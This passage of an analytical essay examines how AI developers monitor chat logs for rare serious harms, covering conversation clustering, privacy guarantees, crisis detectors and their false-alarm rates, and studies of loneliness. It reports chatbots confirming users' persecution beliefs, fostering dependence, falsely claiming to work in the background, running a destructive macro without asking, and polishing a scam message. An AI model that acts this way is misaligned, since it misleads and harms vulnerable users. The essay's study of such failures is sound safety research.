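Suppose a certain harm shows up in one of every 100,000 conversations. A sample of a million should contain about ten cases. The people affected talk about different things, so suppose the cases are spread evenly over five clusters, two in each. If Clio drops every cluster with fewer than 50 conversations (an invented figure), it will drop any of the five that are that small, along with the two cases in each. Even if all ten cases formed their own cluster, it would be too small to keep.

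More often, the two cases will be in a large cluster of ordinary chats on a similar subject. That cluster is large enough to be kept, but its name won't mention them. In a cluster of 1,000 conversations, there is about a 10% chance that either case is among the 50 random summaries given to the model that writes the name. Even then, the model is instructed to choose a name that reflects most of the summaries and not "only one or two". The safety version, which has no minimum size, has the same problem. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare patterns, even very serious ones.

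A larger sample would contain more cases, but they would still be a tiny share of each cluster. A sample of 25 million conversations would include 250 cases, or 50 in each of the five clusters, and analyzing it would cost only about $12,200 at 2024 prices. But it would also include 25 times as many ordinary chats. Analysts could ask for more and smaller clusters, but that might scatter the cases further.

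Narrowing the sample first would work better. Clio can ask a model a yes-or-no question about each conversation and cluster only those that get a yes, as Anthropic did before the 2024 US elections. If one conversation in 1,000 got a yes, including all ten cases, those cases would make up 1% of the remaining conversations instead of 0.001%. But the analysts would then need some idea of what they were looking for, which would give up part of the method's main advantage. A broad question, such as whether the user seems distressed or confused, would preserve more of that advantage than a narrow one.

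### Why slow decline is hard to see

Clio treats every conversation as a separate point, but some harms are only visible across many conversations. A man might ask Claude about the nature of reality in the first week and about a theory of physics in the third. In the sixth week he might ask for help with a letter to a government agency, and in the eighth he might ask how to deal with a wife who doesn't believe him. Each chat could fit in an ordinary cluster, but someone who read all four in order would worry about him.

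Random sampling makes this worse. If the man has 40 conversations and the sample includes 1% of all conversations, the chance that it contains at least two of his is about 6%, and Clio would not connect them even if it did. Each outside study also draws a new sample, so researchers can't look for the same people again a month later.

A developer could instead summarise all the conversations from each account in order, and then cluster these histories. This might group people who were getting worse in similar ways, although each history would still stop at the last chat. It would also be much more intrusive, because a two-month history of somebody's life identifies them far more easily than a single request. Anthropic's reasoning about privacy relies partly on each study using a separate sample, and the company says it would have to reconsider its assumptions if it supported research over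 time.

### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots things they may never have told anybody else, and many critics would say a company should not go through those conversations, even with a machine. A user who asks for advice about a miscarriage or a debt has not obviously agreed to have that conversation analyzed. A system that can describe millions of private conversations for safety could also describe them for advertisers or a government. Tamkin and colleagues discussed government access with outside experts on civil liberties, and accept that some users may find Clio invasive.

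The argument for clustering is that it adds little intrusion if it reveals only broad patterns, because the company already stores the conversations and runs classifiers on them. It also reduces the need for employees to read transcripts. A company that refuses to examine how its product is used will fail to notice when it is hurting people.

This is a good reply for the research version of Clio if its protections work. Anthropic gave a group at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the clusters in the 2026 pilot. The group could not identify anybody, but it did link one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially, which will make the data safer to publish but rare harms harder to find.

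*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of Clio filled with synthetic medical chats and found that a determined outsider could extract private details from it. Anthropic acknowledged the risk but considers such an attack impractical on its real system. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the Imperial audit assumed too weak an attacker, and that Clio needs a mathematical guarantee of privacy.

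The reply is weaker for the safety version, which keeps small clusters and lets staff trace a conversation to an account. These features make it better suited to finding severe harm, but they give users less privacy. Users have to trust the company's rules about who may look and what those people may do. Citing the research version's privacy tests to defend the safety version would be misleading.

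### Clustering with a formal guarantee

Differential privacy provides the kind of guarantee that Annamalai and colleagues want. It limits how much any single record can change the published results. Let x and x′ be two sets of conversations that are identical except that one of them contains an extra conversation. An analysis M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results E,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

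Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger privacy. With ε = 1 and δ close to zero, including your conversation can multiply the probability of any result by at most about 2.7. An outsider who studies the results therefore learns little about whether your conversation was included or what it said.

*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Google Research that clusters conversations with such a guarantee. The system adds random noise when calculating the cluster centres and when counting the conversations in each cluster, and it skips clusters whose noisy count is too low. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The system also adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model describes each cluster using only the most common keywords, not the conversations themselves.

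The researchers tested it on a public set of chats and measured how many of the topics found by a simplified copy of Clio also appeared in the private results. The table shows how coverage fell as they strengthened the privacy guarantee.

| Privacy | ε for cluster centres | ε for keywords | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 91% |
| Very low | 10 | 5 | 72% |
| Low | 8 | 4 | 46% |
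| Medium | 4 | 2 | 27% |
| High | 2 | 1 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the very low setting to 300 at the high one. A model acting as judge still preferred the private summaries in most comparisons, perhaps because they were more concise. But when it scored the two kinds of summary separately, both averaged under 1.4 out of 5.

The loss of coverage is a serious problem for severe harm. A strong privacy guarantee requires hiding anything that depends on only a handful of conversations, including a harm that appears in ten conversations out of a million. The fixed keyword list may also lack a word for a new kind of harm. Liu and colleagues also note that their guarantee protects individual conversations rather than users, so someone who has discussed the same illness in 50 chats gets weaker protection than someone who has mentioned it once.

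Better algorithms may reduce the loss, but no algorithm can both publish a pattern based on ten people and strictly hide each of them. It would make sense to use formal privacy guarantees for data that leaves the company, and to let a few authorised staff search for rare harms under strict rules.

### People who read the chats

Companies also pay people to read conversations. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes including whole conversations. The contractors rate replies to help OpenAI improve them, including by making ChatGPT less sycophantic. They don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first but acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models,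 and Meta told Fortune (2025) that it employs contractors to improve its training data and limits the personal information they see.

A person can notice things that a two-sentence summary leaves out, such as a joke that is meant seriously, or a user who has stopped mentioning friends. But the Project Lily contractors are there to judge the chatbot's answers, and they can read only a tiny share of the chats. Suppose 300 of them each read 100 conversations a day, 250 days a year. Together they would read 7.5 million conversations a year, including about 75 cases of our one-in-100,000 harm. Each reader would see one case every four years on average, and would have no reason to think it was part of a pattern.

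Clustering and human reading therefore work best together, because readers can use clusters to find the conversations that deserve attention and can check whether each cluster's name is accurate. Contractors who already read chats for other reasons should also have an easy way to report any that worry them.

Both methods depend on users being frank. Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Yet nearly half had discussed their health with a chatbot, and over a third had discussed their finances. So concern about privacy doesn't stop people from confiding in chatbots. They may confide less if they expect somebody to read what they write. A person who works with the Project Lily prompts told Cox that users probably don't imagine a contractor analysing their chats, and the people in the survey may not have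 imagined it either.

If users became more guarded, developers could lose much of what they gain from clustering. In the invented example from the first section, a developer saw about 34 of every 1,000 severe harms. If clustering helped it build detectors for 70% of the signs that appear in stored chats, up from 50%, it would see about 47. But if users also became more careful, so that signs of harm appeared in 30% of cases instead of 40%, it would see only about 35. The users who stopped disclosing these signs would probably include many of those at greatest risk, such as people who fear that mentioning suicide will bring the police.

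A developer could measure this effect by showing a random group of users a clearer notice about who may read their chats, then comparing how often health, debt or suicide came up in that group's conversations and in everyone else's.

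## The case for searching conversations for signs of crisis

Clustering can reveal a harm that a developer hadn't thought of, but it is a poor way to count a rare one. Once the developer knows what the harm looks like in a chat, it can write down the signs, have a classifier search for them in a large random sample of chats, and estimate how many users show them in a week. It can then change the model and check whether that number falls.

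Unlike published cases, a random sample of users isn't skewed towards the cases that reach reporters and lawyers, and it can show how common signs of crisis are. If 700 users in a sample of a million show these signs, the rate is 0.07%.

### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI searched real ChatGPT conversations for signs of crisis in 2025. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains that the company first wrote guides, which it calls taxonomies, to the signs of three problems and to good and bad replies. Outside experts reviewed the definitions. After the search, OpenAI retrained the model and measured its replies again.

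The table gives its estimates of how common each problem was. It also shows how much the update reduced replies in real use that fell short of the guides, and how the old and new versions of GPT-5 scored on deliberately difficult test conversations.

| Problem | Users in a given week | Messages | Fall in bad replies | Test score, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 27%, 92% |
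| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts) | 65% | 77%, 91% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% | 50%, 97% |

With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. The three groups overlap, so we can't add them together.

The figures for messages suggest that if users with signs of psychosis or mania sent as many messages as the average user, about one in seven of their messages contained such a sign. If they sent three times as many, it was about one in 21. Either way, the detector did not flag most of their messages, and a reviewer who read a few at random could easily miss the problem.

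OpenAI calls the numbers its "current best estimates" and warns that they may change materially as its definitions, methods and users change. Because the conversations are so rare, small differences in how the company measures them can change the result a lot.

The estimates are based on signs in chats, so they don't show how many people were ill, how many would have been ill without ChatGPT, or what happened to any of them. The yearly share can't be worked out from the weekly one either. If the same people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, the yearly share would also be 0.07%, but if different people did so each week, it would be about 3.6%.

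Even so, the work led OpenAI to add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard tests for future models. A company can write tests like these only after it has defined the problem.

The improvement in replies is harder to judge, because OpenAI used the same guides to train the model and to grade it. Clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o, a large gain but smaller than the jump from 27% to 92%. A reply can also follow the guide perfectly without helping the person who reads it.

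### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose 700 of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector with a sensitivity of 90% finds 630 of them and misses 70. If its specificity is 99.9%, it also wrongly flags about 999 of the other 999,300 users. So only 39% of its flags are correct, even though a detector this accurate would be excellent by most standards.

OpenAI describes the same problem and says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. It compares the task to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

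A developer that simply counted its flags would report 1,629 users, or 0.163%, which is more than twice the true share. But it can correct the count if it knows how often the detector is wrong. Let p be the true prevalence, q the share of users flagged, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. Then

q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

The first part is the true cases that the detector catches, and the second is the false alarms. Solving for p gives

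p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In our example, the fraction is 0.000629/0.899, or about 0.07%. Epidemiologists use this correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The correction works only if the error rates are right, and for rare events specificity matters far more than sensitivity. The next table shows what the developer would conclude from the same 1,629 flags under different assumptions about its detector.

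| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.85% | 0.014% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.070% |
| 90% | 99.95% | 0.126% |
| 80% | 99.9% | 0.079% |
| 95% | 99.9% | 0.066% |

An error of 0.05 percentage points in the specificity could cut the estimate to a fifth of its true value or nearly double it. Measuring specificity that precisely takes a lot of reading. If staff ran the detector on 10,000 users they knew were well, they would expect ten false alarms if the specificity were 99.9% and 15 if it were 99.85%, and chance could easily produce a difference of five. They would need about 100,000 users to tell the two apart.

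Checking the flags takes less work. If reviewers read a random 400 of the 1,629 flags and judged about 155 to be real, the developer could estimate that the detector had found about 630 true cases, without measuring its specificity. The missed cases are harder to estimate. There are 70 among the 998,371 unflagged users, so reviewers reading at random would find one for about every 14,000 people. They would do better to concentrate on users whose scores fell just short of the threshold, and then read a smaller sample of the rest.

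Searching conversations for signs of crisis only works if reviewers can recognise those signs. The clinicians who graded ChatGPT's replies agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, and recognising mania in a stranger's messages may be no easier.

OpenAI published its estimates without the detector's error rates, so outsiders can't tell whether 0.07% is a raw count or a corrected one. If it is raw, the detector's specificity must have been at least 99.93%, because even if every flag was false, it can't have flagged more than 0.07% of the healthy users. If it is corrected, its accuracy depends on error rates that nobody outside the company can check.

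A developer can tell whether a problem is growing without knowing its exact rate, as long as the detector's error rates stay the same from week to week. With the error rates in our example and a sample of ten million users, a rise from 0.07% to 0.08% would add about 900 flags to a total of about 16,300. Chance differences between two such samples would rarely exceed 400 flags.

One of the best arguments for having a detector in place before it seems necessary is that it provides earlier figures to compare with later ones. When OpenAI restored the flattering version GG in April 2025, it was not searching chats for distress, so it had no such figures. Improving a detector every few months also makes comparison harder, and OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. A company could keep running the old detector alongside the new one so that at least one series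 of numbers stays consistent.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

OpenAI searched for signs that a user was already in trouble. Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million Claude conversations for what they call disempowerment potential, which may come earlier. A conversation has this potential if it could distort the user's beliefs about reality, lead them to make value judgments that aren't really their own, or lead them to act against their values.

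The paper's example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might distort his beliefs by convincing him that the forest is only degraded scrubland. It might pressure him into putting economic needs first when he cares more about the trees. Or he might be short of time and ask it to write his public comment, which might not express what he thinks.

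The analysis had four stages. A model first filtered out conversations where disempowerment was very unlikely, such as requests for help with code. A model then rated the remaining conversations for each kind of distortion, on a scale from none to severe, and for conditions that might make it worse, such as the user's vulnerability. Next, a model described the relevant behaviour without identifying the user. Finally, Clio clustered the descriptions, and the researchers read the summaries.

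The most common severe type was reality distortion potential, which the model detected in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Rates were much higher in chats about relationships, lifestyle, health and wellness than in technical ones, so the average is a poor guide to the risk for someone who mostly asks Claude about their marriage.

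In some of these conversations, users told Claude elaborate stories of persecution, and it replied that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED". In others, users asked it to write all their romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges, and to tell them which emojis to use and how many hours to wait before sending. Some users called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions.

Most of this is probably not severe harm. Someone who sends a love letter written by Claude may be embarrassed, or the letter may be welcome. But a person who becomes certain that he is being followed could lose his job or attack somebody, and a developer that waits for signs of psychosis may identify him late.

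Sharma and colleagues also looked for "actualized" disempowerment, where the chat shows that the distortion occurred. They found actualized reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720, including those of users who had adopted conspiracy theories that the chatbot endorsed and then acted on them. They found actualized action distortion in 0.018%, or about 270, including those of the users who regretted sending messages Claude had written.

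They call these rates a likely lower bound because a transcript usually doesn't show what the user did next. If a woman leaves her husband on Claude's advice and never tells Claude she did, they count her case only as potential harm.

That is a good argument about missed cases, but false alarms would inflate the measured rate. If the model wrongly flagged one conversation in 2,000 as actualized reality distortion, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, slightly above the reported 0.048%. So 0.048% is a lower bound only if the model made far fewer errors than that.

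The researchers then examined conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential appeared to rise, particularly after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about that time, but Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to the models, partly because different kinds of people may have started leaving ratings. A random sample taken every month would have avoided that problem.

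The most important result may be that conversations with moderate or severe potential received higher approval ratings than average, for all three kinds of distortion. The researchers also tested a preference model. Developers use these models to train chatbots by predicting which of two replies is better. The model sometimes chose the more disempowering reply, even though its makers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones.

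Some of this has an innocent explanation, since people may reasonably like being told what to do when they are tired or frightened, and some of them will have received good advice. But the finding means that a developer can't assume a satisfied user is safe, which is a serious problem for any method that starts by looking for unhappy users.

### Starting from the user's mood

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method of this kind developed by OpenAI. Reasoning models, which Sheahan calls AI judges, read past ChatGPT conversations and look for places where the user's mood gets worse. For each change in mood, a judge assesses whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain it, and gives its reasons with quotations. Models then group the problems into common themes. The method uses only conversations from people whose settings allow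 OpenAI to learn from their data.

Searching for signs of crisis relies on the idea that people react when a chatbot fails them, even if they don't realise that it has. The developer can look for these reactions without a list of possible failures. Sheahan found that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave.

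Some of the failures caused real losses. One user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data. ChatGPT didn't ask what the user meant, and wrote a macro that deleted entire rows without making a backup. Another user waited for hours because ChatGPT kept promising to finish work in the background, which it couldn't do. The judges found these cases because the users came back and complained.

In a third example, ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card, a common request in romance scams. The judge caught the conversation only because the message's pleas made the user seem distressed. Sheahan calls this "a fortunate catch". A more professional scammer would have asked for a cheerful message, and the judge would probably have missed it.

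The judges could also compare OpenAI's models from conversations alone. They found that GPT-5 made fewer untrue statements than GPT-4o but had a less colloquial tone, which matched what users had been saying on social media. More capable models made better judges. GPT-5 was better than two older models, o3 and o1, at finding real problems without raising false alarms, and its severity scores were closer to those of human experts. OpenAI included more problem cases in that test than occur in ordinary use, so the results don't show how many false alarms the judges would raise in ordinary chats.

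A signal that doubles the chance of finding a violation can still miss most violations. Suppose that users' moods worsen in 10% of conversations, and that those conversations are twice as likely as the others to contain a violation. Only about 18% of violations will then be in the conversations that the judges examine, and the rest will be in conversations where the user seemed fine.

The missing cases of severe harm may be the worst ones. A man who believes ChatGPT has helped him discover a new law of physics is likely to become more excited as the conversation goes on. The people who emailed Sam Altman in March 2025 were delighted with ChatGPT. If it had told them they were wrong, they would have been upset, and the judges would have been more likely to notice them.

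A developer could reduce this problem by having the judges look for unusual changes of mood in either direction, or by adding a random sample of conversations from contented users. Either would produce many more false alarms, because sudden happiness is common and usually has an ordinary cause, such as getting a job or fixing a bug.

### Who reads the flags

A company can estimate prevalence without reading every flag, but if it wants to help a particular person, somebody or something has to respond.

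OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles possible violence and other breaches of its rules. Classifiers, reasoning models and other automated tools flag an account or a conversation. Trained reviewers then consider the flagged messages alongside the surrounding conversation and any pattern of behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag or ban the user. They pass a limited number of cases on for closer investigation, in which staff use structured criteria to assess the risk.

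At OpenAI's 2025 rate, about 1.2 million people a week show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each person can get through 240 in a 40-hour week, so reviewing them all would take about 5,000 reviewers, plus more to check false alarms.

The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that goes through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. A woman called Sarah felt as though she read people's diaries for a living.

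Even a small daily shortfall in review soon creates a long delay. If 1,000 flags arrive each day and reviewers can read 800, they will have 6,000 unread flags after a month. If they read flags in the order they arrive, a new one will wait more than a week. That delay matters little when the company is using the flags to improve its next model, but it is far too long when the aim is to help someone who plans to die by suicide that night.

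The company can hire more reviewers, raise the threshold for a flag, or rank the flags so that reviewers read the most worrying cases first. Raising the threshold shortens the queue but misses more people. Ranking is better, especially if it uses an account's history, since a single frightening message may be a line from a novel, but a month of them is probably not fiction. A better detector would also help. In our example, if the specificity rose from 99.9% to 99.99%, false alarms would fall from 999 to 100 and reviewers would have less than half as much to read.

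### Help inside the chat

ChatGPT can respond to signs of suicidal intent without waiting for a reviewer. It gives the number of a local crisis line, encourages the user to talk to a professional or someone they trust, and in the most serious cases tells them to seek emergency help. OpenAI also moves some sensitive conversations to safer models. A false alarm usually does no more harm than showing someone a telephone number they don't need, so the company can set a low threshold for responding.

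In 2026 OpenAI added safety summaries, which are notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. The company reports that safe responses improved by 52% in cases of possible harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm on GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy.

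Carrying notes into later chats should help detect slow decline, which methods that judge one conversation at a time tend to miss. The lower accuracy score is a reason for care, because a mistaken note that someone is violent or suicidal could affect how ChatGPT treats them in those chats.

Advice in a chat also has limits. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT had directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times before he died. Suggesting a crisis line may have little effect after the first few times, and another person may need to know that the user is in danger.

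### Parents and trusted contacts

Since the autumn of 2025, parents have been able to link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's. They can't read the teenager's conversations, but if OpenAI's system and its trained reviewers detect signs of acute distress, the company may notify them by email, text message or push notification. It tells them only what they need to know to keep the teenager safe.

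An alert reaches a parent only if the family has linked the accounts, the detector fires and a reviewer reads the flag in time. In October 2026, the Los Angeles Times covered a report that the system had failed to alert parents (Chakarian, 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*). That same week, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, had found that guardrails in the teenagers' version of ChatGPT weren't working as promised.

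Outside tests like these are a good way to measure sensitivity, because testers who write the messages themselves know that an alert should follow. A company searching real chats never has a complete list of the teenagers it missed. But an adult pretending to be a suicidal 14-year-old may write more plainly than a real one would, and the tests can't measure how many false alerts parents receive.

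False alarms are a bigger problem when the system alerts parents than when it only responds inside the chat. A teenager whose parents are alerted to a joke, or to something the teenager wasn't ready to discuss at home, may stop telling the chatbot anything or move to one that doesn't send alerts. Some teenagers are in distress because of their parents, and an alert could make that worse.

OpenAI announced in April 2026 that it would soon let adult users name a trusted contact, whom the company could notify if the user might need support. This respects the user's choice better than alerting a relative the company picks. But people have to set it up while they are well enough to see why they might need it, and paranoia often turns people against those closest to them. Stein-Erik Soelberg thought his mother was monitoring him, and a message from OpenAI to her would have seemed to him to prove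 it.

### The police and Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI says it notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to other people, but its August 2025 policy ruled this out for self-harm. The difference is defensible, since a visit from armed officers can be dangerous for a suicidal person, and fear of such a visit could stop people from mentioning suicide. But it also means OpenAI's stated policy offers little else to a suicidal adult who has no trusted contact and ignores the crisis line.

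The Tumbler Ridge shooting is the clearest public example of an AI developer flagging a user well before a severe harm. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that the attack injured about 25 people besides the eight who died. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account eight months earlier without telling the police.

The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises the Wall Street Journal's reporting on that decision. Over several days, the user had described scenes of gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the police, and management decided against it.

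The main problem was the company's threshold for a referral, which more detectors would not have solved. About two weeks after the attack, OpenAI said it had since changed its rules and would have referred the messages to the police under the new ones (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages*, 2026). In the policy it published in April, OpenAI says its criteria account for users who may pose a real danger even though they never mention a target, a method and a time.

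There may also have been more messages to find. *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) covers an investigation by the magazine Mother Jones that found the attacker had discussed mass violence with ChatGPT for months. Employees reportedly debated messages from only a few days in June. Some of the messages from those months may have come from the second account, which OpenAI didn't find until after the attack.

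To judge whether OpenAI's threshold for calling the police was reasonable at the time, and not just in hindsight, we would need to know how many other accounts looked equally alarming in 2025 and how many of their owners went on to hurt somebody. If there were five such accounts, the company should have referred them all to the police, but if there were 50,000, the police could not have investigated them properly, and nearly all of the people they visited would have been harmless.

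The second of those numbers is hard even for OpenAI to learn. Banning an account doesn't reveal what its owner does next, and a crisis line that takes a call from a ChatGPT user has no reason to tell the company. Parents who receive alerts are easier to ask. A week after an alert, OpenAI could send them a short questionnaire asking whether their child had been in danger and whether the warning had helped, and use the answers to work out how often its alerts are right. For most adults who trigger a flag, the company could ask only the user.

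## The case for following users over time

The only way to learn what happened to most users after a chat is to ask them. A follow-up study contacts or measures the same people again after they have used a system. It could show whether a woman who asked Claude about leaving her husband did leave him, and whether she regrets it.

People often act on a chatbot's advice. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, cites a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking with it for 20 minutes. The researchers could learn this only by asking people whether they had followed the advice.

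But asking isn't enough, because people come to a chatbot with troubles they already had. Suppose a developer contacts 1,000 people who talked to its chatbot about suicide and learns that 30 of them went into hospital within six months. If 30 of 1,000 equally troubled people who never used the chatbot also went into hospital, the chatbot probably made no difference overall. If only 15 did, the chatbot may have doubled the risk, and if 60 did, it may have halved the risk. The most reliable way to get a fair comparison group is to assign people at random, since any initial differences between the groups are then due to chance.

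### The OpenAI and MIT studies

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI first studied users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT in late 2024, after launching a voice mode so lifelike that some outside testers told it "I'll miss you". The company worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on two studies, one of existing users and one of paid volunteers.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest voice users on at least one day. A pop-up in ChatGPT offered both groups an 11-question survey, and 4,076 people answered. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to find talking to it more comfortable than talking to people face to face, but only a minority of either group felt this way.

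Phang and colleagues also used classifiers to look for emotional content in the conversations of about 6,000 power users over three months. Most of the signs, such as seeking support, were rare or absent in most users' conversations, but a few users showed them in more than half of theirs. The signs became more frequent over time in a small group of users. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or events in those users' lives had caused the increase.

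*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the second study, a randomised trial, in full. The researchers enrolled 2,539 adults in the United States and offered them $100 to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. One group typed, another spoke to a version with a formal, neutral voice, and a third spoke to a lively version that expressed feelings openly. Within each group, some people chose their own topics, while others received a daily prompt that was either personal (what they were most grateful for) or impersonal (how historical events shaped modern technology). This made nine conditions, and about 109 people completed the study in each, 981 in total.

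On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Those who spent more time with ChatGPT did worse on all four main outcomes. The table shows the difference associated with one extra standard deviation of daily use, roughly the gap between a typical user and a fairly heavy one, after adjusting for each person's starting score.

| Outcome | Scale | Average at first measurement | Difference with heavier use |
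|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | 2.22 | +0.03 |
| Socialising with people | 0 to 5 | 3.23 | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | 1 to 5 | 1.45 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use, such as compulsive use | 1 to 5 | 1.20 | +0.04 |

The differences between the nine conditions were also small. People with personal prompts ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent on ChatGPT. The March 2025 paper reports that voice had modest advantages over text, but that these faded with longer use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries later summarized the result by saying voice made no difference.

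The finding about heavy use got the most attention, but the trial couldn't explain it, because participants chose how long to continue after the first five minutes. Phang and colleagues note that people who socialised less at the start tended to use ChatGPT slightly more, so having little company may lead to heavy use as well as result from it. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so the overall fall in loneliness could be due to something else, such as the holidays, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge.

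No one in the trial came close to Adam Raine's alleged use of 3.7 hours a day. The trial's heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, about an eighth as much.

Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed. The criticism was fair, but it was a better reason to run a larger trial than to drop the idea of break reminders, since OpenAI had plenty of users to recruit.

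### Larger and longer studies

The largest trial since then had the comparison group that the MIT study lacked. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half of a large sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with a chatbot of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. The chatbot group became lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with life than the comparison group, and ate more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that the chatbot group still enjoyed the conversations. A developer that looked only for unpleasant conversations would therefore have missed the effect.

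This is good evidence that the daily conversations made people lonelier, but not that the chatbot itself was the cause. The control group didn't spend time each day thinking about their problems, and writing about them in a notebook might have had the same effect. Fréget told Osmonbekov that AI conversations may in some cases "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination". A third group that kept a diary would have helped to separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of thinking about problems every day.

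A smaller trial did include a diary group. Researchers at the University of British Columbia assigned 296 new students to text another student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write one sentence in a diary each day for two weeks. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. The chatbot did no better than the diary and apparently no worse.

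Two more trials found little lasting effect. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks of daily chats with three weeks of word games and found no significant difference in loneliness or social health, although the chatbot users reported a stronger wish for company after one and two weeks. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with the user and assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions for four weeks. The relationship-seeking versions briefly lifted people's mood but had no lasting benefit for their well-being.

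These results may not conflict, because the student trial could easily have missed an effect as large as the French one. According to their plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), Fréget and colleagues expected about 4,000 people per group to complete the study, enough to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. By the same calculation, the smallest difference a trial with about 99 students per group could detect is about 0.4 standard deviations. The French effect could also be real but too small for most people to notice.

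Researchers have followed users for longer without assigning them to groups. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed 2,149 adults in four countries up to four times over a year. People who felt emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for company four months later, and people who used them more for company tended to feel more isolated four months later (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). On a broader measure of social connection, only the first link appeared. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, for about a year and found that sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being.

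Some studies have no comparison group. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) assessed 1,284 new users of Ash, a mental health chatbot, at the start and after four weeks. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes Ash. They deserve credit for asking about grandiosity, an inflated view of oneself that can be a sign of mania. But people often start using a mental health app when they feel at their worst, and many would feel better a month later without it.

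Together, the studies give little support to the idea that chatbots cure loneliness, and the best of them suggests that daily personal conversations make it slightly worse. We can't tell from these studies how often a chatbot contributes to a psychotic episode or a suicide.

### Why trials miss rare catastrophes

If an event happens to a share p of people, the chance that a study of n people includes at least one case is

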